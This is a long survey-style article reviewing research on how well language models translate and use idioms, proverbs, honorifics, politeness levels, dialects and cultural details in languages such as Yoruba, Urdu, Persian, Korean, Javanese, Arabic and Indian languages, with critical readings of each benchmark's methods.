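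Two further conditions help to explain the drop. In the memory condition, the prompt gives the idiom without context, and the model has to pick its figurative meaning. Gemma scored 96% in high-resource languages and 67% in low-resource ones. In the reasoning condition, the prompt includes the context and the idiom's meaning in English, and Gemma's score in low-resource languages rose to 91%. This condition requires little reasoning, because the model only has to match an English definition to an option in another language. But the result suggests that Gemma can read most of these languages well enough and hasn't learned many of their idioms.

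Yoruba is the most extreme case. On the 10% sample, Gemma got 19% and Gemini 89%. These percentages fit a sample of 26 questions, with 5 right answers for Gemma and 23 for Gemini. On all 268 Yoruba questions, the gap was smaller but still large, at 23.9% against 79.5%. GPT-5.2 got only 52%, so the gap isn't simply between open and proprietary models. Gemma's score is no better than guessing. Two other open models also scored exactly 23.9%, which could happen if all three kept choosing the same letter.

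There is some reason to distrust MIDI's scores for small open models. In a separate experiment, Almheiri and colleagues altered the internal activations of two small models to push them towards recall or towards reasoning. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on average, even with the best layer chosen for each task and language. Before any alteration, Llama-3.1 (8B) got 97% on the Vietnamese dialogues, yet its score for Vietnamese in the main results is 23%. Dialogues are half of the Vietnamese questions, so the main score should have been at least 48%. The two experiments must have differed in how the model was run or how its answers were read. On Yoruba, however, both small models stayed near chance in the activation experiment too. Even with the English meaning in the prompt, they got only 14% and 34% on the dialogues, so they probably can't read Yoruba well enough to use the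 hint.

### Translating an idiom

Picking a meaning from a list is easier than writing a translation. R'baiti and colleagues tested 19 language models and translation systems on both tasks with 1,801 Moroccan items and found that the results differed. Their multiple-choice questions always include one literal and one figurative translation, and the figurative one is always correct. A model that favors figurative readings, as Gemini does, would therefore score well without having learned the idioms.

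An example from the 2026 revision of Khan and Akter's *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms*, which first appeared in 2025, shows how much the output can depend on the request. The Urdu idiom *haath pair phool jana* literally means that someone's hands and feet swell up, and people use it for panic. The reference translation of the test sentence is "She completely panicked the moment she heard the sudden news." Gemini-3 gave these versions in response to different prompts:

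- Literal: "Her hands and feet swelled up." The reader gets the Urdu image but would take it for a medical symptom, perhaps an allergic reaction.
- Paraphrased: "She lost her composure and couldn't think straight." The meaning is right and the sentence would suit almost any text. The image is gone, and so is the sense that this is how people talk.
- Equivalent: "She completely freaked out." This is an expression that English speakers really use, and it is as vivid as the original. But it is slang, so it would be wrong in a newspaper report or in the mouth of an elderly narrator.

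A human translator might prefer "she went to pieces", which keeps the idea of a body failing and is less slangy. The best choice depends on who is speaking and to whom, so even an equivalent idiom can be too formal or too casual.

Khan and Akter call the prompt that produced the swollen hands "literal", but it only asks the model to translate the text into English without explanations, which is what most users would type. Gemini-3 gave the right meaning when the prompt asked for natural expressions or a paraphrase, so the error evidently arose in translating the phrase rather than in understanding it.

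A literal translation can sometimes be useful. Another idiom, "a cumin seed in a camel's mouth", describes a salary that is tiny compared with the speaker's expenses. The reference translation is "a drop in the ocean". Annotators gave the literal version 1 out of 5 for both accuracy and cultural equivalence, and 4 for fluency. But many English readers could guess its meaning, and a translator of a novel set in Lahore might well keep it, so the rating scheme suits business letters better than fiction.

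The full dataset has 2,000 Urdu sentences, each written in both Urdu script and the Latin letters people often use in text messages. Khan and Akter scored the translations with XCOMET, a program trained to imitate human ratings, with a top score of 1. Asking for natural expressions that preserve the cultural meaning raised the average from 0.66 to 0.72 in Urdu script, but only from 0.56 to 0.57 in Latin letters, where spelling varies between writers. Putting ten translated examples in the prompt gave 0.81. These gains should be read with some caution, because most automatic metrics rate literal translations of idioms above idiomatic ones, according to *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026).

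The Urdu results mostly concern translation into English, the language in which models have the most text to learn from. Translation into Urdu matters more for people who don't read in English. In one task, the model had to find an English equivalent for an Urdu idiom and then turn it back into an Urdu idiom. For *haath pair phool jana*, Gemini-3 returned a correct but plain Urdu sentence meaning "she became anxious", with no idiom. This is only one example, but a model that does this often would write flat Urdu with no errors that a grammar checker or dictionary could catch.

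### Marketing emails in 15 languages

*Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed human ratings of idioms translated out of English. Seven models translated five English marketing emails, adapted from real campaigns, for readers in 15 places, including Egypt, Kenya, Mexico and Taiwan. Five native speakers of each language, all living in the region, rated the translations (75 raters in total). They imagined receiving each email as a customer and scored it from 0 to 3. A 0 means the text would confuse, disappoint or offend them, a 1 that it has noticeable errors but its main ideas come through, a 2 that it is usable but slightly awkward, and a 3 that it is close to native writing.

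The 75 raters also scored 25 phrases from the emails separately for each of the 7 models, which gave 13,125 ratings. Four phrases are idioms, four are puns and four refer to holidays. The other thirteen are "cultural concepts", meaning words specific to North America or hard to match elsewhere, such as *koozies*, the foam sleeves that keep canned drinks cold. Raters could also mark a phrase as left in English.

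Idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45, compared with 2.20 for holiday references and 2.19 for cultural concepts. The difference between idioms and puns could be due to chance, but both averaged far below the other two categories. The models also left idioms in English more often than anything else.

Puns are hard for a different reason from idioms. An idiom often has an equivalent that a model could have learned, but some puns have none in most languages. For example, a cheese shop's email has the subject line "Will you brie mine?", which works only because "brie" sounds a little like "be". The translator has to write a new joke about cheese and Valentine's Day or leave it out. Other emails use "Feline Good" for cat-themed mugs and "shore enough" for swimwear. A Korean copywriter selling the same mugs would start from Korean wordplay, so the low scores for puns are better evidence of how well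 models translate English advertisements than of how well they write Korean ones.

GPT-5 had the highest average rating for the overall quality of whole emails (2.10), followed by Claude Sonnet 3.7 (1.97), Mistral Medium 3.1 (1.84), DeepSeek V3.1 (1.72), gpt-oss 120B (1.60), Llama 4 (1.47) and Aya Expanse 8B (1.09). The phrase ratings show no statistically reliable difference between the top three. The appendix tables list Anthropic's model as Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which version the raters saw. Even the best average is only slightly above "usable but awkward", which would not be good enough for a company that cares about its brand.

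Four idioms is a very small sample. In the statistical analysis, ratings varied much more between phrases than between strict and lenient raters, so a different four could have moved the average considerably. The analysis also seems to have given phrases left in English the worst grade, although the paper describes it as covering only translated phrases. If so, its estimate of how hard idioms are mixes bad translations with missing ones. The averages of 1.65 and 1.45 cover only translated phrases, so they don't have this problem.

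Van Doren and colleagues report that raters agreed less about idioms and puns than about the other categories. Both of their chance-corrected measures support this for puns, but only one does for idioms. Gwet's coefficient is much lower for idioms (0.11) than for holidays (0.41), while Krippendorff's alpha is slightly higher for idioms (0.40) than for holidays (0.38). Uncorrected agreement was between 73% and 76% in all four categories. It is therefore doubtful that idioms divided the raters more than holidays did.

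All four researchers work at Appen, which sells data services to AI developers. The company benefits if developers conclude that they need more native speakers to check their models. Toloka has a similar interest in the results of the survey of professional writers. A replication by researchers with no commercial interest in the result would help, though Appen's involvement is no reason to dismiss the ratings.

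### Invented idioms

A model can also make up an idiom instead of giving a real one. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models for this in Persian. In one task, the model was given a meaning and had to supply a Persian idiom or proverb for it. In another, it was given an English idiom that has a known Persian equivalent and had to supply a Persian match. Each task had 200 items. Two native speakers classified every answer as correct, a real expression with the wrong meaning, or a nonexistent one, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the results in per cent.

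| Model | From a meaning: correct | Real but wrong | Nonexistent | From English: correct | Real but wrong | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5 | 19.0 | 20.5 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 | 60.0 | 9.0 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5 | 24.5 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 12.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 7.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 22.5 | 38.0 | 39.5 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 76.0 |
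| Qwen3-235B | 7.0 | 23.5 | 69.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 94.0 |

A Persian idiom about a special thread spun separately describes a person who considers themselves superior to others. One model instead gave "a mouse in a haystack", which isn't a Persian idiom. A model also misquoted a well-known line from the poet Saadi, which says that a teacher's strictness is better than a father's love, by turning the strictness into a beating. A learner of Persian would have no reason to doubt either phrase, and checking a dictionary would not quickly settle the matter, because rare but real idioms may be missing from it too.

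Hosseini and colleagues counted word-for-word translations as "nonexistent" idioms, along with invented ones, because the prompt had asked for an idiom. A quarter of GPT-4.1's Persian answers fell into this category when it started from English, but some of those were literal translations rather than inventions. The first prompt also told the models to output only the expression, so they couldn't say that they didn't know one. In ordinary writing, a chatbot can use plain words instead. The rates therefore measure how a model behaves when it has to produce an idiom, and are likely to be higher than in an ordinary email.

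In a third task, the models had to recognise 200 fake idioms. The annotators made some by altering real ones, for instance replacing the moon with the sun in a proverb about the moon not staying behind the clouds. GPT-4o drafted others that imitate the form of Persian proverbs or mention figures from Persian culture. Each model judged every fake twice, once when asked whether it was fake and once when asked whether it was real. GPT-4.1 was wrong in 21.5% of cases with one wording and 7.5% with the other, while DeepSeek-V3 was wrong in 63% and 3.5%. A model with a difference that large probably tends to give one answer regardless of the idiom.

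The lack of genuine idioms seriously weakens this task, because a model that called everything fake would get a perfect score. This flaw may explain why Qwen3, which could hardly produce a Persian idiom, rejected fakes about as well as DeepSeek-R1.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested two LLM judges with web search. The judges agreed with the human labels on 58% to 79% of answers, depending on the judge, the task and the model that wrote the answers. The two human annotators agreed with each other on at least 83%. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, often mislabeled invented idioms as real ones given the wrong meaning. It may be easier to judge whether an explanation of a known idiom is right. *VIVID* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 between an LLM judge and humans for Vietnamese idioms when the judge scored several aspects separately.

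The models in the Persian study are now old, and newer ones may invent less. A more recent benchmark, *WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, November 2026), also includes proverb matching. It covers 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties, most of them forms of Arabic. Seven models had to explain a proverb in English, assign it to one of 20 themes, or supply a proverb from another language with the same lesson. Proprietary models did clearly better than open ones, but all seven struggled with dialects, low-resource languages and proverbs tied to a particular culture. Assigning themes and matching proverbs were especially hard.

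Matching is difficult partly because of the scoring. Chafik and colleagues compare the model's proverb with a single approved answer, by similarity and by exact match. But a proverb about cooperation might reasonably match either of two English ones, "many hands make light work" or "two heads are better than one". A low exact-match score in *WISDOM* therefore doesn't show that a model invents proverbs. The Persian annotators, by contrast, could accept any real idiom that fitted.

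### Using idioms without being asked

None of these studies measures how often or how well chatbots use idioms unprompted. The nearest evidence comes from how Almheiri and colleagues built their dataset. They gave GPT-5 an idiom and asked for a three-turn dialogue ending with it. When the idiom was meant figuratively, they also supplied its meaning. The dialogues in Emirati Arabic, Minangkabau (a language of Sumatra) and Yoruba were so poor that annotators rewrote nearly all of them. Yet GPT-5.2, a later version, answered 87% of the questions about Emirati idioms correctly. This suggests that a model can understand a dialect's idioms and still be unable to write a natural conversation around them, although the problem may have been the dialect in general rather than the idioms.

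Unprompted use is also harder to test, because there is no single right answer to compare it with. Native speakers could mark the unrequested idiom "Nailed It!" for Korean students in *JuICE* because it was in the text, but they can't mark an idiom that a Korean writer would have used and the chatbot left out. A chatbot that avoided idioms would make no idiom errors, but its advertisements would be dull. If a professional writer added a proverb, the edit would look like a matter of taste.

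Researchers could compare the number of idioms in chatbot advertisements with the number in local copywriters' advertisements for similar events. They would also need native speakers to judge whether each idiom suits the occasion, since a proverb can be genuine and have the right meaning but still sound too folksy for a bank.

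## Forms of address, politeness and dialect

A chatbot can avoid an idiom it doesn't know, but in many languages it has to show its relationship to the reader. In English, "Can you help me?" suits a child, a friend or a judge. To say the same thing, a German writer has to choose between *du* and *Sie*, and a French writer between *tu* and *vous*. Hindi has three words for "you" (*tū*, *tum* and *āp*), as does Bengali (*tui*, *tumi* and *apni*). All of these forms are grammatical, but a writer may still judge one wrong for the occasion, as when a professional writer changed *Sie* to *Du* for a village festival.

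Hindi and Bengali also mark respect for people the text mentions but doesn't address. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* if the writer shows her respect and *vaha chikitsak hai* if not. English doesn't make this distinction, so anyone translating the sentence has to choose between the two forms.

### Levels in Korean, Japanese and Javanese

Korean verb endings mark the level of politeness. *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) lists six levels, two of which are falling out of use. One of the paper's example questions for banking apps means "Who is in charge of opening accounts?" The table shows this question at the three levels a chatbot is most likely to need.

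| Level | Korean | Who could say it to whom |
|---|---|---|
| *Hapsyo* (formal polite) | *Gyejwa gaeseol nuga damdanghamnikka?* | A junior employee to a director in a meeting, or a customer to a bank official they have never met |
| *Haeyo* (informal polite) | *Gyejwa gaeseol nuga damdanghaeyo?* | A customer to the clerk at the counter, or one colleague to another |
| *Hae* (casual) | *Gyejwa gaeseol nuga damdanghae?* | A clerk to a colleague who is a close friend, or to a younger one they know well |

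The versions differ only in their last few syllables, but a customer who used the third with an unfamiliar clerk would be rude, and two old friends who used the first would sound as if they were joking or had quarrelled.

Japanese verbs also change with the relationship, and speakers leave out many of the words that would help identify it. *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (2023) gives the example of a boss who asks a junior employee whether there are any snacks left: *Okashi-tte mada nokotteiru?* The sentence contains no pronouns or names. The boss can use the plain verb, but the junior employee would have to use *nokotte imasu ka* to ask the same question. A model given only the words "Are there any snacks left?" has no way to determine which of the two is speaking.

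Javanese separates respect for the listener from respect for the person being discussed. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) gives a sentence about a woman called Srini eating a vegetable dish, written at four levels of politeness. At the plainest level, *ngoko*, the verb for "ate" is *mangan*. At the next level, *ngoko alus*, the verb becomes *dhahar*, which honours Srini, while the rest of the sentence stays casual. Two friends might talk this way about an older neighbour. In *krama*, the verb is *nedha* and other words take polite endings, which honour the listener. *Krama alus* uses both *dhahar* and the polite endings. A writer therefore needs to know who Srini is and who will read the sentence.

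### When nothing states the relationship

An English prompt or source text usually leaves all this out. A model translating "you" into German has to produce a pronoun, and without other clues it tends to use the one most common in similar texts. That may often be right, since most German business emails use *Sie*. It goes wrong when the occasion is unusual or a cue in the text is misleading. For example, the friendly tone and first names of American office emails suggest a closeness that a Japanese employee wouldn't claim with a supervisor.

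Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, tested this with five emails from an employee to a supervisor. Americans working at a large technology company wrote them in English: a request for more time, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. GPT-4.5 translated each one into Japanese under three prompts:

- The plain prompt asked only for a translation.
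- The audience prompt said that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite tone.
- The instructional prompt added rules of Japanese business etiquette, such as addressing superiors by surname and job title.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the first names and added the respectful suffix *-san* or *-sama* to the supervisor's. With the audience prompt it switched to surnames, and with the instructional prompt it mostly used job titles as well. It handled pronouns much better. The English emails had 19 phrases built around "I" or "me", and the translations had at most one per prompt, in the apology, where an explicit "I" accepts responsibility. The model evidently did not need instructions to omit pronouns, as Japanese does. But the plain prompt did not state who was writing to whom, although a careful reader could have guessed it from phrases like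 "the report you asked me to put together".

Switching to surnames may have been easier here than in real use. The published example has placeholders such as "[Supervisor's first name]", which a model can change to a surname placeholder. If a real email begins "Dear Kenji", the model has to get the surname from the user, invent one or keep the first name.

Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7 for appropriate politeness, directness and formality. The plain translations averaged 5.52, the audience ones 5.72 and the instructional ones 5.83. Both improvements over the plain prompt are statistically reliable, but the difference between the two longer prompts could be due to chance. Tenzer and colleagues describe the audience translations as markedly more appropriate, which seems too strong for a gain of 0.2 points. The raters apparently didn't mind the plain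 versions much, but they may have been more lenient than a supervisor who receives an email addressed to "Kenji-san" from a new subordinate.

### Who gets an honorific in Hindi and Bengali

*Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of the forms used to show respect for people mentioned in a text. It covers the opening paragraphs of more than 10,000 Wikipedia biographies each in Hindi and Bengali, including some of gods, animals and fictional characters. GPT-4o labelled 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones as using honorific forms. Checks by native speakers suggest that GPT-4o missed about 15% of the honorifics in Bengali, so the true Bengali figure is probably higher.

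Writers of Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia articles are less likely to use honorifics for people with a bad reputation, for the young and, to a lesser extent, for foreigners. Lord Lytton, a British viceroy of India, has no honorific in either language. Hindi articles also use honorifics less often for women (about 68%) than for men (82%), compared with 85% and 88% in Bengali. These percentages are converted from the published ratios. The education activist Malala Yousafzai has an honorific in Bengali but not in Hindi.

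The researchers then had six models write paragraphs about subjects with the same kinds of attributes. The models either wrote directly in Hindi or Bengali, or wrote in English and translated their own text. When the prompt named the subject, the models on average used honorifics in 66% of the paragraphs they wrote directly in Hindi and 81% of those they wrote directly in Bengali. In translations from English, the averages fell to 45% and 49%. GPT-4o's use of honorifics in Bengali fell from 85% of paragraphs to 49%.

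This would be expected if "he" and "she" don't mark a level of politeness and the models often use the plainer pronoun. But English can't be the whole explanation. When the prompt gave no name and the models made up a character, translation lowered the averages by only about four or five points. For some models the share rose, and Gemma's in Bengali went from 15% to 87%. The prompts for direct writing also listed the subject's age and fame, while in translation the model had to find these in the paragraph. A cleaner test would state the same facts in both sets of prompts.

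It is also unclear whether the models copy Wikipedia's treatment of women. In Hindi paragraphs about named subjects, Qwen 2.5, Gemma and Mistral used honorific forms more often for men than for women. Krutrim-2, a model built for Indian languages, clearly favoured women, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did so slightly. GPT-4o was also more likely to use honorifics for foreigners than for Indians, the reverse of Wikipedia's pattern. Like Wikipedia, it tended to use them for famous people but not infamous ones.

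### Keeping to one level

Even when the prompt states the relationship, a model may identify the right level and still drift out of it. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Korean voice assistants in cars. The researchers told each of eleven models to use a level chosen at random from the three in the table above. An answer passed only if every sentence was at that level. A program checked the verb endings, then three LLM judges voted on the answers it let through. The table below shows the percentage of answers that passed for seven of the models.

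| Model | *Hapsyo* | *Haeyo* | *Hae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 86 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71 | 81 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 83 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64 | 43 | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 73 | 20 | 72 |
| HCX-007 | 24 | 22 | 75 |
| Kanana 1.5 | 29 | 7 | 77 |
| Average of all eleven | 65 | 47 | 85 |

The averages in the last row come from the eleven individual scores. The paper itself prints 55% for *haeyo*, which doesn't match them.

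The models handled casual Korean speech best and often confused the two polite levels, *hapsyo* and *haeyo*. They seem to have different defaults, since Llama could keep to *hapsyo* but rarely to *haeyo*, while Claude Haiku had the opposite problem. *Haeyo* had the lowest average score, although Jeong and colleagues describe it as the most common spoken form and often the default for AI assistants.

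Models from Korean companies did worse than the others. The five in the results, including HCX-007 and Kanana, averaged 58%, 27% and 74%, compared with 70%, 64% and 94% for the other six. Some of the Korean models are fairly small, so this isn't a fair test of whether more Korean training helps, but it does show that buyers can't assume a local model will use local forms correctly.

Under this strict scoring, a model that got each sentence right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 59% of five-sentence answers. Korean speakers often mix *hapsyo* and *haeyo* in polite conversation, so some of the failures might not bother a driver. A slip into *hae* would, because the assistant would suddenly be talking to the driver like a close friend. The results don't separate these two kinds of slip. Outsiders can't separate them because the dataset contains proprietary material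 that the researchers, two of whom work at BMW, can't release.

In Javanese, two people in a conversation should often use different speech levels. Farhansyah and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios that state each speaker's status, such as a student and a teacher. The student should use *krama alus*, and the teacher can answer in *ngoko*. They also had models classify sentences by level, convert them from one level to another, and translate to and from Indonesian. Their corpus has 4,024 sentences, mostly from a dictionary and textbooks. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, struggled with most levels and favoured certain ones, though newer models may do better.

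The example of the student and teacher also shows why copying the user's style is a poor rule. The Korean user who was offended when ChatGPT copied their informal speech had expected an assistant to stay polite. Sundanese, another language of Java, has the same asymmetry. According to *LoraxBench* (2025), a benchmark for 20 Indonesian languages, "want" is *arék* among friends and *badé* to a parent or boss. A boss who writes *arék* to an assistant probably doesn't want it to use *arék* in reply.

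### Persian taarof

Politeness can also depend on how people make and respond to offers, whatever pronouns they use. In the Persian custom of taarof, people make offers they expect others to refuse, refuse things they want, and play down compliments. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver in Iran who says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." An outsider might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the ritual and insist on paying.

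Their benchmark has 450 such scenarios, each with an expected response drawn from academic and cultural sources. Taarof is appropriate in 70% of them and out of place in the rest, for instance when an employee brings a traditional drink for everyone and offers some to the CEO, who should simply accept. Five models played one of the roles, and GPT-4 judged whether each response met the expectation. Its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 50.

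No model got more than 42% right where taarof was appropriate, but they got 76% to 93% right where it wasn't. They seem to accept offers and compliments gratefully whatever the situation. When 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios, native Persian speakers scored 81.8% where taarof was appropriate, heritage speakers (people with a family background in the language) 60.0%, and non-Iranians 42.3%. The models did about as well as the non-Iranians. A program that detects politeness rated 84.5% of Llama 3's responses as at least somewhat polite, though only 41.7% met Persian expectations.

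Translating the scenarios into Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's from 36.6% to 68.6%. The English versions already set the scene in Iran, and removing the country made little difference to the larger models. In *CULEMO*, by contrast, a Hindi prompt hadn't been enough, and naming India raised GPT-4's accuracy. The models evidently had some knowledge of taarof that an English prompt didn't bring out. A writer who wants a Persian email may therefore get a better one by asking in Persian, although the scenarios test short spoken replies, not emails.

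The models sometimes gave the right answer for a bad reason. When a female co-worker offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but explained that men and women in Iran shouldn't share food. That explanation would offend her more than accepting the offer. GPT-4o also scored higher for female users (43.6%) than for male users (30.9%), and the researchers found that the models often justified their replies with rules like "men should pay". Measuring accuracy by the expected action alone probably overstates how well people would receive the replies.

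### Disagreement about the right level

Even native speakers missed the expected response in nearly a fifth of the taarof scenarios. Some may have made mistakes, but others may not follow the etiquette described in the academic sources.

Mukherjee and colleagues provide clearer evidence of disagreement. Two native speakers of each language looked at 100 Wikipedia articles and agreed almost perfectly on which forms the articles used, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.97 for Hindi and 0.89 for Bengali. Agreement fell to 0.75 and 0.60 when they were asked which form they would use themselves in such an article. The speakers easily recognised honorifics but still differed on whether the person deserved one, though four people are too few to show how widespread such differences are.

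Choosing the most respectful form isn't always safe either. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022) notes that not every Javanese speaker understands *krama*, and that fewer people can use it than before. An invitation in flawless *krama alus* might please a grandmother in Central Java but confuse her grandchildren. In Germany, some companies address all their customers as *du*, while others never would. A chatbot writing for a German company needs to know which form that client prefers, because it can't learn this from training on German text.

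### Standard language and dialect

A text can have the right level of politeness and still use the wrong region's dialect. Arabic is the best-studied case. Schools, newspapers and official letters use Modern Standard Arabic, which hardly anyone speaks at home. "What do you want?" is *mādhā turīd* in the standard language, but a man might hear *ʿāyiz eh* in Cairo, *shtabi* in Kuwait and *shnu bghiti* in Casablanca.

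Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, tested whether models answer in the dialect a prompt asks for. Native speakers from 13 countries revised 3,471 short dialogues in standard Arabic and translated them into their own dialects. The models had to add one line to a dialogue, either in standard Arabic or in a named country's dialect. A language-identification program labelled each line. The results are in per cent.

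| Model | Labelled as standard Arabic when requested | Labelled as the right dialect when requested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 45.4 |
| ALLaM (7B) | 82.7 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 78.0 | 16.4 |
| Hala (9B) | 87.4 | 1.6 |

By this measure, even the best model wrote in the requested dialect only half the time. The true rate may be higher, because a single line could often belong to either of two neighbouring dialects. The program also counts an Algerian line as wrong when the request was for Moroccan. It failed to recognise about a quarter of the standard Arabic from the two strongest models, which surely write the standard language better than that. The program's accuracy on lines written by native speakers would be needed to show how high a perfect model could score.

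The LLM judge is even less useful. The judge was GPT-5, and it gave its own dialect replies an average score of 0.96 out of 1. In a translation task, it also rated its own dialect translations above those by native speakers.

The small models fail more obviously, by answering in standard Arabic. Hala, a model specialised in Arabic, chose the culturally appropriate reply in 73% of the dialect dialogues, more than any other small model, yet almost never wrote in the dialect requested. As with Emirati idioms, a model could understand a dialect without being able to write it. *AL-QASIDA* (2024) found the same gap in earlier models, which translated from Arabic dialects better than into them. In one of its tests of whether models produce the requested dialect, GPT-4o was the only one of nine models to score above 13%, and did so for only half of the dialects. The two studies use different measures,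 so we can't tell from their numbers how much models have improved.

These figures apply only to Arabic, but other languages present similar choices. "You have" is *vos tenés* in Buenos Aires and *tú tienes* in Madrid, and *coger*, the usual verb in Spain for taking a bus, is vulgar in Argentina and Mexico. January is *Januar* in Germany and *Jänner* in Austria. When a prompt specifies only "Spanish" or "German", the model has to infer the country, much as it has to infer the relationship between speakers from an English "you".

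In the Philippines, the natural choice is often a mix of Tagalog and English. An office worker in Manila might write *Mag-meeting tayo bukas* ("Let's have a meeting tomorrow"), with a Tagalog prefix on an English word. If a chatbot replaces "meeting" with the Tagalog *pulong*, the sentence is still correct but sounds like an official notice.

Dialect can be the wrong choice, though. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, and many readers expect the standard language in anything formal. A bank in Cairo would normally write to its customers in standard Arabic, even though its clerks speak Egyptian Arabic to them at the counter. Swiss companies likewise send letters in standard German to customers who speak dialect. A model that answers in standard Arabic when the user asked for Moroccan Arabic has failed to follow the request, but if the user asked only for a letter in Arabic, standard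 Arabic may be what a Moroccan professional would have used.

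## Cultural references in stories and everyday writing

A text can use the right dialect and level of politeness and still contain cultural errors, such as the wrong food. Stories are especially prone to these errors because the writer has to supply dozens of local details that the request doesn't specify, such as what guests eat at a wedding or what a child calls an aunt. Everyday texts need fewer of these details but can still include wrong ones, as in the Egyptian advertisement with the wrong foods for suhoor.

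*TALES*, a study of chatbot stories set in India, gives detailed counts of these errors. It also examines whether the models lacked the facts or had them but failed to use them.

### What Indian readers objected to

The researchers first had GPT-4 write English stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in particular Indian places. Nine people discussed the stories in three focus groups, and another 15 commented on them individually. All 24 came from one academic institution, and their average age was about 24. The researchers sorted their comments into seven categories. The comments make the categories easier to understand than their names do:

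- Cliché: a character in a South Indian home wakes to the smell of filter coffee. The reader replied that people there do drink coffee, but not always filter coffee, and that many prefer tea.
- Oversimplification: a wedding in Kolkata has *rangoli*, a word for floor decorations that people know all over India. The reader missed the Bengali word, *alpana*.
- Linguistic error: the narrator calls an aunt "Phuphaji", which means the husband of one's father's sister.
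- Unlikely scenario: all of Pune is abuzz and decorated for a single wedding. "How rich is the person?" the reader asked.
- Cultural inaccuracy: a wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, an ornament for the bride and groom only.
- Factual error: a boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur, where there is no desert.
- Logical error: the priest at a Hindu temple is called Father Thomas.

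Clichés and oversimplifications are opposite faults. The filter coffee is a cliché because it is a local detail that outsiders already associate with the region, while *rangoli* is an oversimplification because it isn't local enough. A model told to avoid clichés could easily oversimplify instead, by replacing the coffee with "a hot drink". One reader said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India."

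### Errors in 540 stories

For the main study, the researchers recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each read five stories set in the place they knew best, some in English and some in their own language. Six models wrote the 540 stories, each about 1,000 words long, in English and 13 Indian languages. The annotators marked 2,925 error spans, an average of 5.42 per story, or about one for every five sentences. Of the stories, 88% had at least one error span.

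Stories in the four mid-resource languages (Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil) had 56% more errors than English stories, and those in the nine low-resource languages, which include Telugu, Marathi and Urdu, had four times as many. Linguistic errors increased most, which means much of the difference comes from spelling, grammar and vocabulary rather than from references to Indian life. The comparison is fairly reliable because the same people read both English and Indian-language stories, so a strict annotator would have raised both counts.

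Cultural inaccuracies, by contrast, fell from 0.8 per story in English, where they were the most common category of error, to 0.7 in mid-resource languages and 0.4 in low-resource ones. The researchers attribute the drop to these stories having fewer cultural details that could be wrong. They had GPT-4 count the culture-specific items in every story, such as words for foods, clothes, rituals and places. The median story had 8 fewer items in mid-resource languages than in English and 11 fewer in low-resource ones.

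This is probably only part of the explanation, because cultural inaccuracies fell by half, while a drop of 11 items is only about a sixth of the average story's 69 or so. The items that disappeared may have been the ones most likely to be wrong. Annotators who had to mark a misspelling in every other sentence may also have paid less attention to whether cultural details such as food were right. If so, the low figure of 0.4 understates how often models misrepresent a culture in its own language.

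The table shows the results by model. Annotators also rated how well they could relate to each story, from 1 to 5.

| Model | Errors per story | Culture-specific items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
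| Qwen3 (32B) | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya (32B) | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama made the fewest errors, but mainly because its stories contained the fewest cultural details. Gemini included almost twice as many and misrepresented a smaller share of them, and readers clearly preferred its stories. Ranking models by error count alone would favor those that leave out cultural details. The share of misrepresented items is also an imperfect measure of cultural knowledge. It apparently includes linguistic and logical errors, since in every row it is close to the number of errors divided by the number of items. Each model wrote only about 90 stories, and all six models are now several generations old. Aya's result is still surprising, because its developers designed it to be multilingual and multicultural.

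The number of errors in a story explained little of how relatable readers found it. The rank correlation between the two was −0.27, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in ranks. Readers may forgive an error such as a misspelled college name, and they may find a story dull for reasons unrelated to errors.

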